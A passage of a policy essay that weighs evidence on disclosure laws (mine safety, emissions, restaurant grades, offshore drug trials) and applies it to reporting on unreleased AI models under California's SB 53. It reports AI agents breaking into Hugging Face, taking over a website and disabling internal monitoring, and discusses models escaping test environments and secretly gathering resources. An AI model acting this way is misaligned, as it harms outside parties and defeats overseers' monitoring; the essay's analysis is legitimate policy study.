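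There was not much pollution to remove, however. In a 2021 study of more than 46,000 wells, the same researchers had found only very small increases in salt near new ones. States also introduced other drilling rules during these years, and operators could withhold some ingredients as trade secrets. Still, the studies of fracking and mines have a big advantage over the early work on the toxics inventory, because someone other than the company measured the result.

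### Emissions that companies already knew about

In 2013 Britain began requiring publicly listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used data from the European carbon market, where independent verifiers check each plant's emissions. The affected companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to a comparison group, with no clear loss of profit margin. The plants' figures were already public, so this effect, like the one in the mines, came from bringing existing information to a new audience. But Britain also set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the disclosure rule.

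Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied the American programme that requires large plants to report their emissions to the EPA. Manufacturing plants reduced emissions by 7.9% after the agency published the figures. Tomar's evidence suggests that managers used the data to compare their plants with similar ones. A manager who learns that a rival makes the same cement with a tenth less fuel has a reason to act even if no investor or neighbour looks at the data. Cheap shale gas was replacing coal in the same years, though, so disclosure may not account for all of the reduction.

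This is probably the most hopeful result for AI, because it doesn't depend on the public understanding the reports. A developer might learn from a rival's report that the rival caught a misbehaving model in an hour, while its own staff took a week. But the two companies would have to measure the delay in the same way, whereas cement makers have long had a standard unit in the tonne.

None of these studies fully isolates the effect of disclosure. Mine inspectors could already close a dangerous section of a mine, factories needed pollution permits, and companies in the carbon market had to pay for their emissions. Managers knew that a regulator with the power to act might also see a bad figure. AI developers mostly don't face such a regulator, so the same disclosures might affect them less.

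### Restaurant grades, and a finding that didn't last

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C to display in their windows. The disclosure was simple, and customers could see it at the door and choose another restaurant. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. For years, the grades were a standard example of disclosure that works.

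Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the effect on illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

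The rise in inspection scores is weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, though the reanalysis doesn't show that customers ignored the grades. An inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may round an 89 up to a 90. An AI law that made companies publish a safety score would put the same pressure on whoever awarded it.

### Sixty years of argument over the securities acts

Economists have disagreed about the American securities laws since at least 1964, when George Stigler compared new shares from the 1920s with new shares from after the Second World War in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*. Relative to the market, buyers did about equally badly in both periods, so he doubted that compulsory prospectuses had helped them. Returns varied less in the later period, but he thought this might be because the riskiest companies had been shut out of the market. Irwin Friend and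 Edward Herman replied that his data contained errors and that the corrected figures favoured regulation.

*Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (Benston, 1973) compared New York Stock Exchange companies that already published their sales before the 1934 Act required it, about three in five, with those that did not. If disclosure helped investors, the second group's shares should have behaved differently from the first group's once the law applied, but Benston found no significant difference. His critics answered that the Act required more than sales figures, so both groups had to change.

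Later findings were more favorable to the laws. The 1964 amendments extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that from the law's proposal until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5% to 22.1% relative to those of similar companies that already reported. Their shares also rose about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Other events could have moved the shares over the longer period, so the 3.5% rise is harder to attribute to other causes.

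All this concerns what investors gained. Greenstone and his colleagues thought the rules may have made managers work harder for their shareholders. That would be a change in conduct, but it would not necessarily protect anyone else. For example, an AI developer could serve its shareholders by rushing a model into use to raise profits.

### When readers can use the information

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people mostly don't read disclosures, don't understand the ones they do read and rarely make better decisions as a result. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws because the laws look like action, cost the government little and offend hardly anyone. Each new disclosure leaves people with less attention for the others.

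But they mainly criticise disclosure to ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as a patient reading a consent form or a borrower comparing mortgages. A quarterly report on how an AI company supervises its internal models would have a few hundred serious readers, some of them former employees of the company. Those readers could summarise it for everyone else.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared more than a dozen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that a policy works if readers get the information when they are making a decision, understand it and change what they do, and if the company then notices and responds. A restaurant grade on the door can meet these conditions because diners see it when deciding whether to eat there, but a nutrition table on a website that no diner visits probably doesn't.

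This view fits the evidence better, because if disclosure always failed, moving records from a government website to a financial report shouldn't matter. The format also has to let readers compare companies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that California's privacy disclosures had no standard format and that critics called them "functionally useless".

### Reports that only officials see

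A confidential report can include details too sensitive to publish. But customers, investors and neighbours never see it, so they can't react to it, and rivals can't compare themselves with it. Whether the report changes conduct therefore depends on the official who receives it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that making auditors independent of the companies they audit can change those companies' conduct. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator, and the auditors, who wanted to be hired again, often passed factories that had failed. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected factories for an arrangement in which the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were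 80% less likely to pass a factory that had failed, and the factories reduced their pollution. The regulator could already shut a factory down, so the public didn't need to see the reports.

California's SB 53 gives officials much less power. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risk out of public view, so the Office of Emergency Services is their main reader. From 2027 the office must publish an annual account of incidents, but the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that it will be anonymous and aggregated. The office can't order a company to stop using a model, so an official who reads a worrying summary would have to persuade someone else to act.

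Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California's law had no systematic way to check what companies reported and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) called the result "disclosure of intent". Events in the law's first year largely supported both criticisms.

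### What companies published under SB 53

Most large AI developers had already written voluntary safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its framework could now be violating the law.

The first public accusation under California's new AI safety law came within six weeks. In early February, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level and that the company hadn't put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed it couldn't. OpenAI admitted that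 the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute shows that publication gave outsiders something to check, but also that a law is weak when it lets each company write its own rules. OpenAI explained what its framework meant in the safety report it released with the model, after it had already made the decision. A drug company that tried to reinterpret its trial plan like this would have to argue with the FDA.

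Developers can also change their frameworks without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Where a developer had published an account of its changes, Zhu checked whether readers could learn from it what had changed and in which direction. They could not for 252 of 392 material changes (64%), or for 30% under a more lenient test that gave credit for a vague mention. Three-quarters of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left out 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

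Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress about twice as fast as before. It later dropped the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material modification to its framework, but developers' disclosure of changes did not visibly improve after the law took effect. Developers failed to identify 60% of the changes in revisions completed before that date and 67% of those in revisions completed afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu also used language models for the repeat coding, and no second person independently checked the results.

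SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list what changed, so a company can comply and still tell readers little. Anthropic lists the changes to the separate framework it wrote for compliance, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the list. By Zhu's count, xAI made 44 material changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026, and it published no account of them. That doesn't prove a violation, because the law doesn't define "material modification". Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which they could do by publishing a marked-up copy.

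Much less is known about the confidential filings. Outsiders can't tell how many quarterly summaries arrived, which companies sent them or whether any official asked a follow-up question. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

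### The break-in that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face break-in was the law's most important test so far. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and shut it out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. At the August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, which in practice settles an open legal question. The law also didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a German website.

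OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited the scope of their investigation. According to Mission Local, the researchers could examine 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. A law requiring the report could have set a wider scope.

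States reacted quickly to the disclosure. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California opened an investigation that month and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that every major lab has the same problem and that it has strengthened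 its safeguards since the incident.

So courts and officials reacted once they knew, as the theory of disclosure predicts. But their reaction can't be credited to SB 53, which hadn't required the disclosure. No fine for breaking SB 53 appears to have become public by early December.

Bonta's suit may also make voluntary disclosure less attractive. He cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, since a company that has to report can't protect itself by keeping quiet.

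In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for attempts to breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might also hinder competitors, and OpenAI could have had both safety and competitive motives.

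California's government now wants to go beyond disclosure. A state report released on 18 November recommends compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout development and wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI that designs its own successors.

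Others think it is too early to give up on transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by policy researchers, treats California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but says the state must get better at checking companies' claims and receive enough information about serious incidents. The law failed at that aim in its most important test of the year, because the evidence about the break-in came from the victim, the company and the investigators it had invited.

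### How little the first year says about conduct

Nobody can yet say whether SB 53 has made any developer more careful. The mine study had years of accident records from before the rule and a large group of mines that the rule didn't cover. AI has no reliable count of incidents before 2026, and SB 53 applied to all the large developers on the same day. The New York and Illinois laws won't provide a comparison in January, because they cover mostly the same companies.

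Even a good count would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company reports two escapes from its test environments in 2026 and eight in 2027. Its staff may have become careless, or better at noticing escapes. The models may also have become capable enough to get past precautions that would have stopped every escape a year earlier. Researchers would need to know how many tests the company ran, how capable the models were and how closely the company watched them.

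OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after the break-in, and that may well be true. But its embarrassing public failure and investigations under other laws gave it reasons to act regardless of SB 53. A better test would be whether companies fix problems they have reported only in confidence. Outsiders won't be able to run that test using California's annual report, because it will combine the incidents and omit company names.

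## Moving the work abroad

A company that finds a disclosure rule too burdensome may take the work to a country without such a rule. This is regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to a place or legal form with fewer duties. But companies also move work to save money, find patients or hire scarce specialists. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the company would still move the work if both countries had the same rules. A company with a malaria drug would still test it in Ghana, because few Americans have malaria. A company that flies Americans to a Caribbean island to test a vaccine on them is probably avoiding rules at home.

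### How much of the work has left

American law bans unapproved drugs from interstate commerce, and an IND is an exemption from that ban. A trial conducted wholly abroad therefore doesn't need one. *Ethical and Scientific Implications of the Globalization of Clinical Research* (Glickman et al., 2009) examined 509 late-stage trials that the 20 largest American drug companies were running in 2007. About a third (157) had no American sites.

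The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, examined 121 marketing applications approved in fiscal year 2008. *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), its report, found that 80% of them contained foreign data. Companies probably did not gather most of this data abroad to avoid stricter rules. Western Europe supplied 58% of the foreign participants, and its regulators are not lax. Britain's regulator, for example, had to authorise the TGN1412 trial before it began.

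China has since become the main competitor. It overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021, according to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to win early trials back. A study in the medical journal JAMA, cited in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, found that the American share of drug-development programmes fell from 48.2% in 2015 to 37.4% in 2024, while China's rose from 8.0% to 32.3%. Most of the change came from growth in China rather than departures from the United States. The world total grew by 82%, with American programmes increasing from about 5,000 to 7,100 and Chinese ones from about 830 to 6,100.

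Australia provides better evidence of companies moving work abroad. North American biotechnology companies sponsor 42% of its Phase 1 cancer trials, according to *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) by IFP, a think tank that wants early trials to start faster.

### Thirty days out of two years

The thirty-day wait after filing an IND is comparable to the waits in China and Australia, according to HHS, although a slow FDA is the usual explanation for moving trials abroad. The longer delays come before and after that wait. On average, sponsors file the IND 380 days after they request a preliminary meeting with the FDA. Afterwards, ethics review and contracts with hospitals can take up to another 13 months. If a trial took the average time before filing and the maximum time after it, the thirty-day wait would be less than 4% of the total.

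Companies spend much of the time before filing on evidence they may not need. FDA guidance recommends data showing that the drug stays stable for the planned length of the trial, but some companies submit more than six months of data for a short study. IFP's industry interviews suggest that companies often validate laboratory tests to near-commercial standards. For a cell therapy, developing and validating one new potency test can take six months to a year.

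The FDA's power to stop a trial is partly responsible for this. An FDA official writes in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors submit too much data because they fear a clinical hold and don't know what the agency wants. So a power to object can delay work even when the regulator doesn't use it. Vague requirements make the delay worse, because a cautious company can't tell when it has done enough.

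### Australia's notification scheme

In Australia, a sponsor notifies the regulator through a short online form, with the trial plan and a summary of what it knows about the drug. An ethics committee reviews both the ethics and the science, including the animal results, planned doses and manufacturing. Like an institutional biosafety committee, it provides expert review outside the national regulator.

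| Step | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing evidence | A separate section of the IND | No separate section; preparation takes 6 to 9 months less |
| Scientific review | FDA | Ethics committee |
| Ethics review | Often starts after the FDA has finished | Same committee, at the same time |
| Hospital contracts | Each hospital negotiates its own | All sites use a common agreement |
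| Change to the trial plan | Goes to the FDA and the ethics boards | Goes to the ethics committee |
| Choice of drug to first dose | About 26.5 months | About 19 months |

The times are IFP's estimates for a typical drug, based partly on interviews, and they vary with the kind of drug. IFP says small companies spend an average of about $2 million a month, so the extra seven and a half months would cost one about $15 million. A whole Phase 1 trial in Australia can cost as little as $1.2 million.

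Australia also offers companies direct savings. Trials there cost about 28% less, and a company without revenue can get back 43.5% of its research spending through the tax system. Some companies would therefore go there even if the two countries had the same rules.

IFP reports that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in safety. That's reassuring but not conclusive. Serious injuries are rare in early trials, so a small difference in risk would be hard to detect, and drugs tested in Australia may not be comparable to those tested elsewhere.

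### The American response

HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026. The department plans to state more clearly what evidence a first trial needs, reduce unnecessary animal testing and encourage ethics boards to start earlier. The FDA is also considering a rule under which a single ethics board would review a trial for all the hospitals involved. HHS estimates that asking only for evidence suited to a first trial could save sponsors 6 to 12 months.

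The most ambitious part is the expedited IND pilot. The FDA (2026) announced its final design on 15 September. A drug company works with a qualified research institution, such as a university hospital or a contract research firm, which advises it on the evidence. The company sends the FDA each part of the application as it becomes ready, so reviewers can raise problems before the formal thirty-day review begins. Applications to join the pilot closed on 30 October. In *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, FDA Law Blog expected the agency to choose participants and start before the end of the year.

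The MRCT Center, which researches clinical trials, supported the aim in its *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) but warned of conflicts of interest among the advisers, as well as extra cost and complexity. In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), the National Center for Health Research opposed the design proposed in June, though it thought that working with outside experts could improve applications.

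Senator Bill Cassidy and the House Appropriations Committee want to go further and have both suggested that the FDA test a scheme like Australia's, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*. Foreign competition can therefore change a country's rules even for companies that keep their work at home.

### The data have to come back

A sponsor that tests a drug abroad still needs the FDA's approval to sell it in the United States. The FDA accepts data from a foreign trial conducted without an IND if the researchers followed good clinical practice, an international standard for protecting participants and keeping reliable records. The sponsor must also submit much of what an IND would have contained, including evidence that an independent committee oversaw the trial.

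An FDA official quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny* said that the sponsor must show that the results are valid, complete and relevant to American patients. In an August 2026 commentary, the agency promised to check more closely whether foreign data are "reliable, inspectable, and ethically derived", as Worst Pills, Best Pills reports. The government is also discussing higher fees for applications without American trial data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026).

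This gives the FDA influence over trials it can't regulate directly, but only when the data arrive, after the volunteers have taken the drug. The inspector general found in 2010 that the agency was unaware of some early foreign trials while they were under way, because the sponsors were running them without INDs. If such a trial goes badly and the company abandons the drug without applying for approval, the FDA may never learn what happened.

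Inspections can't make up for this. The FDA had inspected 45 of the 6,485 foreign sites in the inspector general's sample (0.7%), compared with 1.9% of domestic ones. More than 13,600 people had taken part in trials in Peru, where the agency inspected no sites. Inspectors usually had a week for a foreign visit, including travel.

### A vaccine trial on St. Kitts

From April to August 2016, William Halford of Southern Illinois University tested a herpes vaccine on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts. Most were Americans with herpes who flew in several times for injections, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. Neither the FDA nor an ethics board oversaw the trial. Scientific American reported that the government of St. Kitts and Nevis said nobody had asked for its permission.

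Halford's trial looks like pure arbitrage, because he could have found the same patients at home. It also got around the requirement for acceptable data. Without an ethics committee, the trial's results could not have met the FDA's conditions for foreign trials, but investors, including Peter Thiel, still put $7 million into the research. Thiel invested after the trial had ended, according to KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest for Herpes Cure Launched Rogue Trial*. So a trial can be valuable to its sponsor long before anyone seeks approval to sell a product.

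After journalists exposed the trial, HHS demanded an explanation from Halford's university, whose own review board found "serious noncompliance", KFF Health News reported. Halford had died by then. Running a trial offshore without FDA or ethics-board oversight is not in itself illegal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump adviser backs offshore testing of herpes vaccine*, but the university had its own obligations.

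### Paying for pathogen research abroad

The US government has itself paid for risky research in other countries. In 2014 NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study coronaviruses in Chinese bats, and part of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH awarded the grant months before the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments that October, so its timing doesn't fit some critics' view that American restrictions pushed dangerous work to Wuhan. The researchers also had a good reason to work in China, since the bats they were studying live there.

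Overseeing the work was a bigger problem than the reason for moving it abroad. NIH depended on EcoHealth, a New York nonprofit, to tell it what had happened in a laboratory in Wuhan. It required EcoHealth to report immediately if an engineered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

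The May 2025 order on gain-of-function research ended federal funding for dangerous work in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The July 2026 policy tightened the rules on foreign collaboration. But neither can stop a private donor from paying a foreign laboratory to do a banned experiment if the donor and the laboratory take no federal funds.

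### An AI model that never comes home

The argument that AI developers would escape a disclosure law by moving abroad has four premises:

- A developer can train or run its best model in another country.
- That country, and the law at home, would then require less disclosure.
- Avoiding the duty is worth the cost of moving.
- The developer never has to bring the model back to a regulated market.

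The last premise is much more plausible for AI than for drugs. A drug company earns most of its money by selling the drug, so it must eventually face a regulator. An AI developer can benefit from a model without selling it. Suppose a company trains model A in a country with no disclosure law and uses it to write code and training data for model B. It then releases B in California with a complete and truthful report on it. Unless the law requires the company to disclose which models helped build B, officials learn nothing about A.

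A law could require that information, much as the FDA requires an account of earlier foreign trials. The information would come late, since A might have been in use for months, but the requirement would give the company a reason to keep proper records and would make a false report an offence at home.

The first premise is harder to meet for training than for use. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, a lot of electricity and thousands of advanced chips, which the US restricts from export to some countries. If a company needed 18 months to build a data centre abroad, it would make no sense to build one just to avoid a thirty-day wait. But it might rent one that already exists. In 2025 OpenAI announced data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, for other reasons such as access to energy and investment.

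Once a model exists, moving it abroad is easy. The staff can stay in San Francisco and use a model in Norway over the internet. But sending the weights abroad can count as an export under American law, so the government could require a licence for the transfer. That requirement would not cover a model trained abroad from the start.

The second premise depends on how legislators write the law. A company can avoid New York's RAISE Act without leaving the country, by keeping a model out of the state. A law that applied to the company itself would be much harder to avoid. Since 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, wherever the bribe takes place. A disclosure law could similarly cover every model that a developer or its affiliates train or use, anywhere in the world. To escape it, a developer would have to move its headquarters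 and, if the law reached far enough, give up its American customers, investors and staff.

Such a law would still be hard to enforce. American inspectors have no automatic right to enter a data centre in another country, and even a large agency like the FDA rarely inspects foreign sites. Officials could demand records from the parent company, but they would have trouble proving that the records were complete.

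A company without customers would be the hardest to keep under American disclosure rules, because it has no sales to lose by moving abroad. Safe Superintelligence is one example, and it already has offices in California and Tel Aviv. But it still needs investors and computing power. Congress could require American cloud companies to report their customers' very large training runs, including those in foreign data centres.

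The third premise, that avoiding the rules is worth the trouble, depends on what the law requires. Drug companies go to Australia to save about seven and a half months, and the thirty-day notice accounts for little of that. A short form with a clear list of questions would give an AI developer very little reason to move, but a year-long approval process would give it a strong one. Vague requirements could also be burdensome, especially if officials could stop the work whenever they found a filing inadequate.

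### Few signs of AI developers leaving

No leading AI developer appears to have moved its research to another country to avoid a disclosure law. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter rules, since the existing laws are new and require little. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI still have their headquarters in San Francisco. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

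Smaller companies have moved, but for other reasons or in the opposite direction. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, probably in part because the US restricts investment in Chinese AI. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes a company leaving the US, which has no general federal duty to disclose frontier models, so the move is poor evidence that such duties drive companies away.

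Unpredictable government may give AI companies a stronger reason to leave than disclosure rules do. *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) reports that Austria wanted to attract leading AI developers to the EU after the export-control letter disrupted Anthropic in June 2026. Companies that moved would face more disclosure law, but they could read the rules in advance. However, Europe has far less computing power to offer. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had supported deregulation told Politico the administration's improvised restrictions were worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

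Keeping a product out of a market is an easier way for developers to avoid a rule based on sales than moving abroad. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an image-capable version of its Llama model in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. A company that withholds a product loses some customers, but it doesn't have to move its engineers and can still use the model internally.

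The drug figures show that American development kept growing while China's grew much faster. Similarly, even if American AI developers stayed in the country and obeyed a disclosure law, foreign rivals who were never subject to it could catch up. Requiring American companies to report the work they do abroad would not prevent this, and a law that slowed them down a lot could make it more likely. A duty to send a notice probably wouldn't slow them much, but developers would still have reason to threaten to leave, since Washington has already made drug trials easier in response to foreign competition.

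## The argument for copying these regimes in AI, premise by premise

A duty to report unreleased AI models would give American developers some work that many foreign rivals don't have. The case for imposing it anyway has five premises:

1. Work on AI models that nobody outside the company can use may still harm outsiders or greatly affect their lives.
2. A law can tie the duty to report to an event that the developer will recognise.
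3. Someone who receives the report can use it.
4. Reporting does not itself cause more harm than it prevents.
5. The gain is worth the delay and the lost innovation.

If all five are true, developers should have to report such work before release.

The argument doesn't lead to licensing, because none of its premises is that officials should be able to forbid the work. But much of the public debate is about an "FDA for AI". Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, defines FDA-style regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto over the product, but someone can reject the veto and still want the report.

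### Harm to people outside the company

The Hugging Face break-in shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Carpenter adds that there is little risk of anyone seizing a drug that failed its trials and putting it to another use, but an abandoned AI model could still be valuable to a thief, and little besides good cybersecurity would prevent the theft.

Stix and colleagues worry about much larger harms. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could gather resources while doing its developer's AI research. Or a company could use AI to speed up its research so much that it gained enough power to threaten democratic government before outsiders noticed.

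These larger harms are hypothetical, and the known incidents were small by comparison. But the premise is only that unreleased work *may* do harm, and a laboratory must register its plague bacteria even if it has never had an accident. Doubts about the larger harms matter more when legislators decide how much disclosure to require. Someone who expects nothing worse than the Hugging Face break-in has good reason to accept a short form but reject one that runs to two hundred pages.

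### An event the developer will notice

Before Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide use by its staff, it set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would misbehave, according to Charnock and colleagues. A company that does this knows when wide internal use begins, so a law could require the report at that point.

Carpenter doubts that AI models are distinct enough to regulate as products. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so statisticians can pool their results. But engineers can easily adapt an AI model into many versions, and future models may produce new models themselves. If every version counts as a product, the regulator will have too many to examine and will miss the dangerous ones, but if only a few count, some dangerous versions will escape review altogether. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly finds that the FDA's methods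 suit finished applications best, and that it may be impossible to list the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance.

This is a serious problem for a regulator who has to decide whether a model is safe, but less serious for one who only wants to know which models a company has. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal that would avoid counting versions. A developer would write a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe for a particular use, and report again whenever a change invalidated that argument. Fifty adapted versions with the same abilities and permissions might share one line in a report, but a version that could change training code without human review would need a full report.

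The weakness is that the company decides when its own argument has failed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could be frequent, which might tempt companies to rush their reports. They would require a report at least every 90 days regardless. No single trigger would have produced useful information in time in all three of the 2026 cases, so this premise is true only of a combination of triggers.

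### Someone who can use the report

Outsiders have already found problems that AI companies missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. American and British government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and their findings helped strengthen the safeguards. But all of these testers had access to the systems themselves, and a written report would have told them much less.

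The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that the FDA's most useful lesson for AI may be how to produce information. Before the agency existed, drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked. Once they needed evidence to sell a drug, a field of expertise developed around that evidence, which doctors and insurers could also use. The institute thinks that even requiring AI companies to keep FDA-style records would greatly improve on current practice, partly because the companies would learn more about their own systems.

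But the institute also attributes the FDA's power to its control over sales. Companies cooperate because they can't sell a drug without the agency's consent, and the agency's influence falls once it has consented. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised after five years. A developer that uses its model internally is in much the same position as those companies, because it already has the use it wants from the model.

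Officials without a veto can still warn the likely victims, ask for more tests or propose a law. Stix and colleagues suggest that government could also provide energy and better security in return for information about internal models. Carpenter would treat a registration rule as an experiment to see how much useful evidence a minimal duty produces and how often companies ignore it. The violations that officials discovered would give them a minimum estimate of noncompliance.

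Whether this premise is true depends largely on the legislature. Studies of disclosure in other industries suggest that reports change conduct when a reader understands them and can respond. If the filings go to an office with no AI experts, the premise is false. Who pays the experts also matters. The FDA pays for much of its drug review with fees from drug companies and regularly has to show them its budget, which the AI Now Institute thinks gives the industry leverage over the agency. Fees would be even riskier in AI, where a handful of companies would pay nearly all of them.

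### When a report does damage

Suppose an AI company publishes the share of its computing power it uses for internal research, and the figure jumps from 30% to 60% in three months. Charnock and colleagues warn that rivals might respond by speeding up their own research. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could also help an intruder, or the models themselves, evade the monitoring.

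Publication can have less obvious drawbacks. A company that has to publish its failures may stop looking for them. American factories appear to have cut their emissions after seeing that similar plants did better, but an AI company could use a competitor's weaker safeguards as an excuse not to improve its own.

Charnock and colleagues' split between public summaries and confidential details works well for information about monitoring, but less well for information that bears on the race between companies, because even a short summary can reveal that a rival is pulling ahead. The share of computing power used for internal research therefore probably belongs in the confidential report. If the law separately requires a company to run the tests, the company can't stop looking for failures.

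The premises about usefulness and harm hold only if the regulator can keep companies' reports secret and check that they are true. If the regulator's computers are less secure than the companies', a thief could learn every developer's weaknesses from one place. A false report is worse than no report if officials rely on it, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't confirm much without access to the models and the systems around them. Such access is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report in 2026, though they did so voluntarily.

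### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, later supported the idea, saying the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they had been "proven safe", as with drugs. The White House chief of staff soon played this down.

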